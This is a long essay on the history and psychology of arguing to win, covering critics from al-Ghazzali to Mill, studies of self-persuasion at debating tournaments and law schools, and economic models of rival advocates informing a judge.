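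The training seems to use doubt mainly to lead students to doctrine. Perdue explains in *Tibetan Buddhist Debate* that Buddhists trace suffering to a failure of wisdom, and that debate is part of the effort to see things as they are. According to *Who is a Proper Opponent?*, Gelug scholars stress debate's role in teaching more than the competition. Their model opponent is someone who learns something new by inference.

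Monks memorise many of the texts they will debate, and they normally defend the positions in their own college's manuals. A challenger may attack any of these positions, and often nobody announces the right answer at the end. But the monks have already learned an authoritative answer from the curriculum, whereas in Paris students received it later. A monk can finish a debate unsure about a particular argument and still be quite sure of Buddhism. Some scholars also toured other monasteries to debate people who had learned from different teachers, which must have made it harder to mistake a local answer for the only possible one.

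### Complaints about disputing to win

The most detailed complaint comes from *The Book of Knowledge*, which the Persian jurist and theologian al-Ghazzali (also spelled al-Ghazali) wrote around 1100. *Al-Ghazali*, a biographical essay, recounts that he stood out for his skill at the debates held at court by the vizier Nizam al-Mulk, who then gave him a chair of theology.

Al-Ghazzali accepted debate under eight conditions, including that people meet in private, discuss cases likely to arise, and choose opponents they can learn from. He said a debater should look for the truth as he would look for a lost object, without minding who finds it. As an example to follow, he tells how a woman interrupted the caliph Umar in front of an assembly to correct him, and Umar said that she was right.

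Al-Ghazzali says that people who dispute in order to win fall into envy, pride, rancour and other vices. Some investigate a rival's early life and even look for a skin disease to mention if the argument goes badly. Their judgement suffers because they hate to see the truth come from an opponent. They use every trick to deny it until contention becomes "a second nature" and they can't hear anything without objecting. In signal detection terms, the debater's threshold for accepting claims rises first for his rivals and then for everybody, including, al-Ghazzali says, the Quran.

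Al-Ghazzali also noticed that a debater may spend a long time alone with a colleague without speaking, then start a controversy as soon as other people arrive. Because this compares the same man with and without onlookers, it suggests that the audience provokes much of the arguing. However, al-Ghazzali presents the observation as common knowledge and names no cases.

He replies to defenders of rivalry that encouraging people to study doesn't make it praiseworthy, any more than bringing boys to school makes ball games praiseworthy. He accepts that an ambitious scholar can help others while ruining himself, like a candle that burns itself out so that people can see.

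Descartes wrote in *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that he had never seen the disputations of the schools reveal an unknown truth, because each side wants to win and makes the most of what merely looks true. He added that people who have long been good advocates "are not afterwards on that account the better judges". His claim that practice does not improve judgement is milder than al-Ghazzali's claim that it does damage.

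Disputations served largely to teach and examine students, and they could do that without discovering anything. In the same passage, Descartes also says he had never met a critic both as rigorous and as fair as himself, which makes him a doubtful authority on the value of critics. Four years later, he nevertheless published his *Meditations* with other scholars' objections and his replies.

John Locke studied and taught at Oxford and took an early dislike to scholastic studies, according to the biographical article *John Locke*. In *Of Study* (1677), he advised students to avoid the "maze of words and phrases" that people had invented to teach disputing. He gave his reasons in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), a book of advice on bringing up a gentleman's son. He warned that a boy who learns to dispute will become an "insignificant wrangler" who prides himself on contradicting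 people or, worse, will question everything and believe that there is no truth to look for, only victory.

A wrangler is overconfident, while a boy who questions everything has the general distrust that Plato feared. Locke also tells parents not to let a son admire disputing in others, so he seems to have thought that onlookers were at risk.

Locke blamed the way disputes worked. The opponent never accepted an answer and the respondent never yielded, because whoever gave way would look like "a poor baffled wretch". Students who must reject good and bad answers alike get no practice in treating them differently. But Locke did not object to controversy itself. He wanted a boy to learn to reason well by reading the theologian William Chillingworth, whose best-known book is a long reply to a Jesuit.

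### Mill's defence of the schools

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought that education had lost something when it gave up disputation. He had been a debater himself, and *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXVI* lists speeches from 1823 to 1829. He argued that people who never have to defend a belief gradually forget what it means. Medieval disputations made sure a pupil understood both his own opinion and the opposite one, and could support the first and refute the second. Someone who learns only from teachers and books doesn't have to hear both sides, and Mill observed that the weakest part of anyone's case is usually the reply to opponents.

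He also defended what he called negative logic, which means finding faults in a theory without putting anything in its place. He agreed that this would be a poor place to stop. But he thought that outside mathematics and the physical sciences, nobody really knows a subject without doing the kind of thinking that an active controversy demands. Locke's pupil who questions everything may have learned only negative logic.

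Mill thought the "incurable defect" of medieval disputation was that the arguers took their premises from authority instead of reason. A student could learn to draw correct conclusions from Aristotle or scripture without asking whether Aristotle was right. But relying on authority also protected students from endless doubt. Students without it have to judge the premises for themselves, which Plato thought beginners do badly.

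Later in the chapter, Mill concedes that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme. He expects calmer bystanders to benefit, which is close to al-Ghazzali's point about the candle.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Al-Ghazzali and Locke both describe how people who lose face by yielding stop yielding, even to good arguments. Descartes and Locke could both have taken their complaints from ancient writers, and Locke had read Descartes. But Al-Ghazzali wrote more than five centuries before them, about a different legal and religious system. His agreement with Locke is fair evidence that the danger comes from the contest rather than the faults of one university.

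None of these accounts can show how often disputation harmed students. They also lack a comparison group of similar students who learned by another method, so a quarrelsome graduate may already have been quarrelsome when he arrived. Al-Ghazzali says scholars took up controversy because rulers rewarded it, and would have taken up any other science rulers favoured, so their envy and pride may have come from ambition rather than from debate.

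The witnesses were also far from typical. Al-Ghazzali gave up his chair in Baghdad during a religious crisis, and Locke disliked scholastic exercises from the start. Among those who valued debate, Mill chose it and Dreyfus stayed for fifteen years. A student who disputed for a few years and became a slightly better or worse judge had little reason to write about it.

### Should students argue against their convictions?

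The main complaint about American college debate concerned sincerity. Theodore Roosevelt, who graduated from Harvard in 1880, wrote that he was glad he had never taken part in contests that assigned speakers a side regardless of their beliefs. He accepted that lawyers have to argue this way, but on political questions he wanted colleges to produce young men with strong convictions on the right side. He thought these contests taught students that their convictions had nothing to do with their arguments. Debate could have this effect even on students who judged arguments very well.

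As tournaments grew, they required teams to argue for the topic in some rounds and against it in others, a practice debaters call switch-side debating. The topic for 1954–55 was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists was then coming to an end, and several institutions refused to let their students debate the topic.

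*'See It Now' May Picture Winstead* (1954), an article in Wake Forest College's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, reported that the military academies at West Point and Annapolis had banned the topic. The Navy said that arguing for recognition would amount to upholding the communist party line. West Point proposed debating farm subsidies instead. A congressman warned one student that quotations from the student's speeches "may embarrass you for the rest of your life". Four teachers' colleges in Nebraska also banned the topic, and one college president there told Time magazine that students should not spend half their time arguing the communist side.

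Much of this concerned what onlookers might think of the speakers. Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, replied that nobody assumes a student in a debate believes what he says, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Pusey Assails Ban on Red China* (1954). One Harvard professor worried instead that boys who got the idea that they could question political decisions would make worse officers, the Crimson's *Debate Club Protests Ban on Topic* (1954) reported. West Point still hosted its annual tournament on the topic, but its own team could only watch, according to the Crimson's *Council Enters West Point Debate; Academy Team Does Not Compete*.

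In 1957 Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, objected to switching sides on ethical grounds. As Greene and Hicks recount in *Debating Conviction*, he argued that a "public statement is a public commitment", so tournaments should not require students to say what they don't believe. Defenders answered that debate was like a laboratory, where students could safely try out arguments and test their beliefs. Most tournaments had also replaced large audiences with a single expert judge, so there were few members of the public to mislead.

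Dennis Day, another defender, argued that the real danger to democracy was too much conviction. He thought that arguing against their own views would teach students to express other people's and commit them to debate as a way of making decisions. Other defenders said that switching sides made students more tolerant of minority views and more willing to accept a better argument. But learning to find something to say for every position may not make students better at judging which one is right.

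Greene and Hicks criticise this defence. In their earlier article, *Lost convictions* (2005), they connected it to a Cold War liberalism that treated free speech as proof of American exceptionalism. They also compare the debater's distance from his own beliefs with the impartiality that professional experts claim, and suggest that debate trains students to join that class. They don't conclude that students should argue only for what they believe. Their history explains why Americans came to value switching sides, but a practice with political origins could still improve judgement.

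*Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debating website The 3NR, explains that students quote the article in tournament rounds to attack switch-side debating, and offers passages to quote in reply.

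## What does arguing to win do to the arguer's own judgement?

Theodore Roosevelt objected to college debates because they gave speakers a side regardless of what they believed. The same feature makes debating tournaments useful for research. A lawyer who believes in her client's case may have taken it because she believed in it already. When tournaments assign sides at random, the arguers on each side start with similar opinions on average, so if their opinions later differ, the assignment is the likely cause.

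Researchers studying debate tournaments and law schools have found that people start to favour whichever side they have to argue, often within an hour, and that reminding them to be neutral does little to prevent it.

### Self-persuasion at debating tournaments

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Most were students, and the debaters had more than two years of experience on average. Each debate has four two-person teams, two supporting a motion and two opposing it. The organisers assign the sides at random. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and the debate lasts about an hour.

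The debaters filled in surveys at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and again after the debate but before hearing who had won. One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of free movement, and it shows how the three main measures worked:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters stated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen passport-free area did the UK more harm than good. If true, this would help the proposition.
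- **Confidence.** Debaters estimated the chance that the proposition side would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Leaving out their own debate kept their opinion of their own skill out of the answer.
- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

For the first two measures, debaters could win a prize of between €5 and €50 for accuracy. Their chance of winning it was

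1 − (R − r)²

Here r is the probability the debater stated, written as a fraction, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who says 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if the statement is true and a 36% chance if it is false. If she believes the statement is 80% likely to be true, her overall chance is 84%. Saying 60% or 100% instead would lower that to 80%, so she does best by stating the probability she believes.

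At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, proposition and opposition debaters gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposition debaters rated facts that suited the proposition 7.2 percentage points more likely than opposition debaters did. They also rated proposition teams in other rooms 5.9 points more likely to win. Schwardmann and colleagues call this self-persuasion. The gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance.

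The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked more polarising topics, or that journals may have preferred large effects. The gap in factual beliefs varied widely by topic. It was more than three times the average on a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, and close to zero or slightly reversed on a few other motions.

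Some debaters might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. At the end, 19% of those who tried to guess the purpose of the research were right. When Schwardmann and colleagues left these people out, the gaps before the debate hardly changed.

### Did the debate bring opponents closer?

An hour of argument gives both sides the same information, so impartial listeners should end up closer together. The debaters mostly did not.

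| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence, online tournaments only (percentage points) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. If debates had halved the gap in factual beliefs, the study would have had a 79% chance of detecting it, so the two sides' beliefs probably did not converge much, though they may have converged a little. The two sides still differed by about 4 points on the second day of the online tournaments, when debaters answered the factual questions from the opening survey again.

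At the online tournaments, the number of arguments debaters could list for the other side rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 afterwards. They knew the opposing case better but still favoured their own about as much as before, although Aristotle thought that someone who has heard all the contending arguments is better placed to judge.

Political disagreement, by contrast, appeared to shrink. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the proposition rated factual claims that favoured it 4.6 points more likely to be true than other debaters did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that debate can narrow a disagreement when people are not competing over it. Sides were assigned at random, so many left-wing debaters argued the right-wing side and vice versa, and nobody had a consistent reason to defend their own politics.

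### Were the debaters less accurate?

When two groups with the same information give different probabilities, at least one group must be wrong. But self-persuasion can still make some arguers more accurate. If a factual claim that suits the proposition is true, a proposition debater who becomes surer of it moves closer to the truth.

Schwardmann and colleagues compared debaters at the online tournaments with adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions but had no side to defend. Adjudicators had a 69% chance of winning the accuracy prize, and debaters had about 65%. The researchers treat this difference as the cost of self-deception, which is €2 on a €50 prize.

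The average shift in beliefs looks too small to explain a difference that large. Because sides are assigned at random, a shift towards one's own side helps about as often as it hurts. Under the prize rule, moving every answer four points towards the debater's own side would lower the chance of winning by less than 0.2 points. Either a minority of debaters shifted a lot, or adjudicators, who tend to be more experienced, knew more.

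The prize rule also gives some evidence about calibration. Debaters and adjudicators would both have done better by answering 50% to every question, which wins 75% of the time. A well-calibrated person can't expect to do worse than that, which implies that both groups were too sure of their answers. The online tournaments used only 30 factual questions, though, so a few surprising facts could have lowered everyone's score. And since the adjudicators did badly too, arguing a side can't be the whole explanation.

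Self-persuasion is a form of myside bias, the tendency to accept claims more readily when they suit one's own side. Here, debaters developed it within minutes of being assigned a side by draw. The surveys measured which side's claims debaters favoured, so they can't show whether debaters had also become harder to convince in general.

### Law students and negotiators

Lawyers have to advise clients as well as argue for them, and a lawyer who overrates a case may lead the client into a losing trial. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) studied moot court competitions, where students argue an imaginary appeal, at four American law schools over two years. Students were assigned a side at random and typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. After the competition, they overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been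 assigned.

Arguing a side can bias the arguer's judgement quickly. Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, reports an experiment with 391 law students. Groups of three acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, with one student representing the government, one the defendant, and one playing a judge. In most semesters, students learned their roles in class, read a short summary of the case and argued it for ten minutes. They then predicted who would win.

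Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the student judges. Spamann notes that the 30-point gap between the two sides would also appear if 70% of students had judged the case neutrally and the rest had followed their role, so it doesn't mean that every advocate was biased.

In the last two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points among other students who got their roles in class, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because only 51 advocates saw the reminder, it may still have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't eliminate the gap.

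Descartes wrote that practice as an advocate doesn't make people better judges. Spamann's students at least show that legal education doesn't protect the arguer's judgement, even though American law schools strongly emphasize that much legal argument could go either way.

Other experiments asked people to negotiate disputes about facts. Schwardmann and colleagues list the results of one from 1993, in which 160 participants took opposite sides in a fictional lawsuit. The two sides' predictions of what a judge would award differed by about $14,500, and their views of a fair settlement by about $17,700. Settling saves both parties legal fees, but if their predictions differ by more than those fees, each may expect to do better in court. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several such experiments and concludes that self-serving judgements of fairness are an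 important cause of failed negotiations. It also reports similar judgements in real disputes between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

The bias can also outlast the role. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) had participants act for the prosecution or the defence in a criminal case and then asked them to predict the court's ruling. Participants' predictions still leaned towards their old side after they had given up the role, even when they expected substantial pay for accuracy.

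### Distrust of the other side

Al-Ghazzali complained that disputants hate to see the truth come from an opponent. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) tested whether people in a contest view their own case favourably and their opponent unfavourably. They also tested for a related tendency they call otherside bias, in which people expect the opponent's view to be distorted in the opposite direction.

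An account by Temple Law School describes an experiment in which participants read ambiguous evidence about whether an employee had stolen money. Some represented the employee, some represented the employer, and others were neutral advisers who had to be fair to both. Those who represented the employee took the most favourable view of him, and the neutral advisers' views fell between those of the two sides.

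Each advocate also estimated how the opposing advocate saw the evidence. They were right to expect some bias, since they did disagree, but they overestimated it. Someone acting for the employee thought the employer's advocate was more convinced of the employee's guilt than that advocate was. Simon and colleagues argue that such mistakes fuel conflict. A negotiator who thinks the other side can't be reasonable has little incentive to make a reasonable offer.

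This distrust is directed at the opponent. Participants were much less biased when they estimated how a neutral authority would view the case, so they seem to have known that a fair-minded person might disagree with them. People who distrusted everything would have no reason to treat a neutral authority differently from an opponent. Still, this knowledge doesn't fully correct the bias, since Spamann's students were biased even when predicting what neutral judges would do.

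### Why do arguers persuade themselves?

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers suggest that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because a speaker who believes what she says shows fewer signs of nerves or doubt. On this view, a debater's bias helps her win even though it makes her less accurate.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who study the psychology of reasoning, see this effect as a by-product of how human reasoning developed. Their argumentative theory holds that it developed mainly for exchanging arguments with others. People look for reasons that support their own position and are easily satisfied with them, but they examine other people's arguments more carefully. A group can benefit from this division of labour, which would explain why people often solve a problem better together than alone. An arguer preparing by herself collects reasons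 for her position with nobody else to examine them and, as Schwardmann and colleagues describe the theory, fails to allow for how selectively she searched.

The tournaments provide some evidence for the by-product theory. After preparing, debaters could list almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. The estimates are valid only if nothing else affects both the arguments debaters find and what they come to believe, which is hard to check. Even so, most of the change in factual beliefs seems to come from something else.

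Engel and Glockner suggest that people distort their reading of the evidence to fit the conclusion they favour. A prosecutor who thinks the defendant guilty may start to find an unreliable witness more convincing, and then use the witness as further evidence of guilt. Wanting to win probably makes this worse. Engel and Glockner describe experiments in which people investigated a case of cheating on behalf of either a university or a student. They were told to be fair and objective, but they began to hope that their own side would win, and those who hoped for it more were more biased.

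The evidence that self-persuasion helps people win is weak. At the tournaments, adjudicators gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. In the moot courts, however, Eigen and Listokin found that legal writing instructors rated their overconfident students lower. Perhaps conviction helps speakers but hurts writers, who have to anticipate objections. Another possible explanation is that weaker students are more overconfident to begin with.

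The other half of Mercier and Sperber's theory, that people judge other people's arguments well, is harder to reconcile with the tournaments. Debaters heard an hour of opposing arguments and remembered some of them, yet the gap between the sides barely changed. Mercier and Sperber could reply that nobody in a contest has a reason to concede a good point. Schwardmann seems to agree, and told Carnegie Mellon University that people who want to avoid self-persuasion may need to work together more.

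### Does long practice help?

Plato worried about boys who had just discovered disputation and expected older students to cope better. The tournaments allow a rough comparison by experience, though not of beginners. After preparation, the two sides' factual beliefs differed by about 10 percentage points among debaters with less than the median number of years in debating, and by about 4 points among those with more. The gap was also smaller, by a similar amount, among debaters who had done well at earlier tournaments than among those who had not.

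But experienced debaters overrated their side's chances in other rooms by about as much as newer ones did. They may have learned to treat individual facts with caution while still being too confident in the case as a whole.

Even the improvement on facts may come from selection rather than practice. People choose how long to keep debating, and those easily carried away by their own arguments may give up sooner or win less often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first year or assign places on a debate programme by lottery.

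Awareness of self-persuasion doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it either. Experienced members of the debating world expect it in others, yet people in that world still succumb to it. The adjudicators, many of them former debaters, predicted a gap of about 10 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, and the actual gap was about 8. Their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right.

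Schools often have other reasons to teach debate, such as improving reading or getting more pupils into college. A programme could do both without improving anyone's calibration, because ordinary exams don't measure how sure pupils are of their answers. A critical thinking test comes closer, since it may measure whether a pupil can tell a sound inference from an unsound one. But the law students' trouble began when they had a side to defend, and pupils taking such a test usually don't have one.

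### Does arguing the other side cancel the bias?

Defenders of switch-side debating hoped it would make students more willing to accept a better argument. Tournament debaters often switch sides, but usually between motions rather than on the same one. In the experiments, each debater argued in up to five rounds, with a new motion and a randomly assigned side each time. The effect on factual beliefs lasted into the second day, after debates on other subjects, so switching sides between motions didn't remove it.

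Mihael Jeklic, who studies legal decisions, came closer to testing a switch on a single question. His earlier experiment, reported in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023), found that advisers' predictions of a court award favoured their own client and that attempts to correct this had little success. In two later experiments, which Lewis (2025) summarises in *Lawfare*, law students took sides in a simulated civil dispute. Without any intervention, the two sides differed by more than a standard deviation in both their ratings of the arguments and their predictions of the court's award.

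Some students read the case believing they represented the other side, and only then learned whom they really represented. This removed the bias from their ratings of the arguments but only reduced it in their estimates of the award, which still favoured their client. A lawyer could apparently describe each argument fairly and still give the client too optimistic an estimate of the award.

Jeklic asked another group to produce and evaluate arguments for both sides, much as Aristotle and Mill recommended. Their ratings of the arguments became less biased, but their estimates of the award did not. A third group worked under the threat of dismissal if they got the estimate wrong, which reduced bias on both measures. This is surprising, because raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference at the debating tournaments. Losing a job may matter more than missing a prize, or the threat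 may have made students see their task as being accurate rather than winning.

Telling people to consider both sides has had mixed results in other studies. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, students acted as expert witnesses for the prosecution or the defence in a case of alleged child sexual abuse. Telling them to look for arguments for and against the allegation did not stop them from favouring the side that had hired them. More specific tasks have sometimes worked. Spamann cites an experiment in which negotiators wrote down the weaknesses of their own case beforehand, which eliminated both the bias and the failed negotiations it had caused. In another, people gave separate probabilities for each element of a calculation and then saw what their answers added up to, which also removed the bias. Neither experiment involved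 lawyers or questions of law.

Even if the gap disappeared completely, that would not prove that switching sides improves judgement. A student who reads a case as the plaintiff's lawyer and then switches to the defendant's side may pick up opposite biases that cancel out. Her estimate would then be neutral on average, but she might be no better at telling a strong claim from a weak one. To test this, researchers could have debaters argue one side of a motion, both sides in turn, or neither, and then ask them all to judge a mix of true and false claims about it. If switching only balances the biases, those who argued both sides should do no better than those who argued neither.

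## When should rival advocates lead a judge to the truth, in theory?

People who have to argue a side soon start to favour it, so the judge of a debate usually hears from two biased people. Economists who study courts and lobbying build this bias into their models, where the advocates care only about winning and the judge may be naive or even prejudiced. Under some conditions the judge still reaches the decision that all the evidence supports, but under others the result of the debate is worthless as evidence.

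### Evidence that advocates can hide but not forge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advocates who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. For example, a company can keep a safety report private but can't change its findings.

A sophisticated judge may need only one advocate. Suppose a buyer knows that the seller of a car has an inspector's report rating it from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 will show the report. The buyer can then infer that a seller who doesn't show his report has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 gains by showing his too. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his report. But this works only if the buyer knows that the report exists and what the seller wants.

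An unsophisticated judge takes the evidence at face value and infers nothing from silence, so a seller with a 4 can keep quiet. An opponent can make up for this. Suppose a customer sues a builder, both have all the documents, and the full set would lead the judge to award $60,000. If the documents shown so far point to $80,000, the builder can bring the award down to $60,000 by producing everything the customer left out. If they point to $40,000, the customer can raise it to $60,000 by producing everything the builder left out. Whenever the award is wrong, one side has the motive and the means to correct it, so the judge reaches $60,000 without having to infer anything from silence.

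*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) uses similar reasoning. Each side can always reveal everything, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither can do better than it would if everything were revealed.

According to *Paul Milgrom*, a biographical article, the argument requires that the parties are equally well informed, that both have access to verifiable evidence, and that one of them prefers the decision a naive judge would make with full information. These conditions don't always hold. If only the builder has the invoices, the customer can't produce them, which is one reason courts order parties to hand over documents. If two drug companies argue about whose painkiller works better, and both drugs damage the liver, neither company has any reason to mention the damage. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when interests are not sufficiently opposed, a judge may need both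 competing advocates and a sophisticated scepticism about what they leave out.

The argument also fails if advocates can invent evidence. Michael and colleagues addressed this in their debates about science fiction stories by letting debaters show judges verified quotations.

Real judges seem closer to the naive kind. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) ran an experiment in which participants saw a biased selection of information. Anyone who understood the bias could easily correct for it, but almost no participant did so optimally, though their choices were far from random. If that is typical, people who hear only one advocate will often be misled, and hearing an opponent will help them more than it helps the sophisticated car buyer.

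### Advocates who know different things

In most models of this kind, every advocate has the same information. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) instead studies advocates who each have their own evidence, as when two experts run separate tests. If disclosing evidence costs nothing, each advocate hides exactly as much as he would if he were the only one. The judge gains evidence from a second advocate, but rivalry does not make either advocate more candid.

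When evidence is burdensome to disclose, adding a rival advocate can leave the judge worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more information to move the other, on average, towards his own view. An advocate with good evidence may therefore keep it to himself, expecting the other advocates' evidence to bring the judge closer to his view anyway. If all the advocates reason this way, the judge can be worse off with several than with one. When concealing evidence is the burdensome option, rivals help the judge instead, because an advocate who expects their evidence to undo a deception has less reason to attempt it.

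### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

Someone has to find evidence before anyone can disclose it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two partisans may be better at finding it than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in simple notation.

Suppose a minister can choose project A, choose project B or leave things as they are. There may be a good reason for A, for B, for both or for neither. Looking for each reason costs K and succeeds with probability x. If only one reason turns up, the minister chooses that project. If both turn up, they cancel out and she leaves things as they are, as she does if neither turns up. Evidence is hard to specify in a contract, so she can only base the searchers' pay on the decision.

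Suppose x is 0.6 and a neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the minister picks a project. If he looks only for a reason to favour A, he has a 60% chance of the bonus. If he looks for both reasons, he earns it only when he finds exactly one, which has a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The second search costs him K and makes the bonus less likely, so he won't do it. Paying him when nothing changes doesn't help either, because he could earn that money without searching.

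Now suppose the minister hires an advocate for each project and pays each one only if her project wins. The advocate for A wins if she finds a reason and her rival doesn't. The chance of that is x(1 − x), or 24%. An advocate can't win without searching, so a bonus of K/0.24, a little over four times the cost of a search, is enough to make each of them search. The minister gets both searches and pays 2K on average, which is what they cost.

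When evidence is harder to find, a neutral investigator will look for both reasons only if the bonus is large. With x at 0.4, a second search raises his chance of the bonus from 40% to 48%, so the bonus has to be 12.5K. The minister then pays 6K on average, while two advocates would still cost her 2K.

This advantage depends on tying pay to the decision. If the minister could pay separately for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do both searches. The model also assumes that nobody hides what they find, but real advocates will sometimes find evidence that hurts their own side. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds that a single adviser has more incentive to look for evidence the more her opinion differs from the decision maker's, but she also reveals less of what she finds.

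It can also matter whether the advocates work at the same time. Suppose the advocate for A finds her reason early. The advocate for B can then achieve a stalemate at best, and if a stalemate earns no reward, she will stop looking. Rewarding stalemates keeps her working, but it also rewards advocates who never searched. Beniers and colleagues show that the minister can avoid this by having one side go first and basing the other's reward on what the first side found. They think this helps explain why spending ministries submit their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, taking turns means a slower decision or less evidence.

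### Can a biased jury still get it right?

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out prejudiced and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked what to show. The jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

A simplified trial shows how this can happen. A cyclist sues a driver for $250,000. The driver is in fact 60% to blame, so a fully informed jury would award 60% of the claim. Each investigation costs $1,000 and has a 60% chance of turning up something that helps the cyclist and a 40% chance of turning up something that helps the driver. Each side shows the jury only what helps its own case. The jury awards the cyclist a share of the claim equal to her share of the items. Each side keeps investigating until one more item would cost more than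 it is worth, which gives two conditions:

S·b/(a + b)² = c/p

S·a/(a + b)² = c/(1 − p)

Here S is the sum at stake, c is the cost of an investigation, p is the driver's true share of the blame, and a and b are the numbers of items the cyclist and the driver present. Dividing the second condition by the first gives a/b = p/(1 − p), so the cyclist's share of the items equals p. In this trial she presents 36 items and the driver presents 24, and the award is 60%. Because the facts are mostly on her side, a useful item costs her about $1,670 on average and the driver $2,500.

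Prejudice need not change the award. If the jury starts out as if it had already seen 10 items in the driver's favour, he presents only 14 more. The cyclist still presents 36, and the award is still 60%. But if the jury starts out as if it had seen 30 such items, the driver presents nothing and the award falls to about 55%.

Unequal resources do more damage. If the driver's insurer can investigate at half the cyclist's cost, the award falls to 43%, even though the facts are the same and both sides produce evidence. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* suggests that complaints about jurors' biases and simple rules of thumb may be overstated. On these figures, a reformer would do better to worry about one side outspending the other than about mild prejudice among jurors.

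Public controversies often lack these safeguards. The economist Jesse Shapiro modelled two interest groups that pay to find advocates with scientific credentials, who then represent them in the press. Such advocates are easier to find when experts disagree, so their presence can be informative. But when the stakes are very high and the experts probably agree, competition between the groups can reduce what voters learn. A group with enough at stake will presumably find a credentialed advocate, and a voter who sees one expert on each side can't tell whether the profession is split evenly or 98 to 2. In a later version of the model, Shapiro found that voters can remain uninformed even when the journalist knows the truth, and that disclosing her partisan leanings helps. He offers the model to explain lasting public ignorance about climate change.

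### Epistemic learned helplessness

A voter in this position might decide to stop listening. The blogger Scott Alexander defends that response in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. Psychologists say that animals and people show "learned helplessness" when they stop trying to escape something unpleasant because they have learned that nothing they do makes a difference. Alexander applies the idea to people who have learned that they can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

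When Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and the replies to them, which won him back. He went back and forth several more times, until he read other cranks. Each had a seemingly unanswerable case, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these convincing arguments had to be wrong, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

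He argues that this correctly applies Bayes' rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is not evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the belief he started with.

The same rule shows how much a debate should move a judge. Let r be the share of debates that the right side wins. After a debate, the odds that a claim is true are:

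- **If the claim's defender wins:** the earlier odds × r/(1 − r)
- **If the claim's defender loses:** the earlier odds × (1 − r)/r

Suppose a judge starts out 70% sure of a claim and r is 60%. Out of 100 such claims, 70 are true, and their defenders win 42 debates and lose 28. The other 30 are false, and their defenders win 12 and lose 18. So 42 of the 54 claims that win are true, and a win should raise the judge's belief to about 78%. Of the 46 that lose, 28 are true, so a defeat should lower that belief only to about 61%. If r is 50%, neither result should change the judge's belief.

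| Debates the right side wins | Belief after a win | Belief after a defeat | Correct if the judge ignores the debate | Correct if the judge always sides with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.21 | 70% | 90% |

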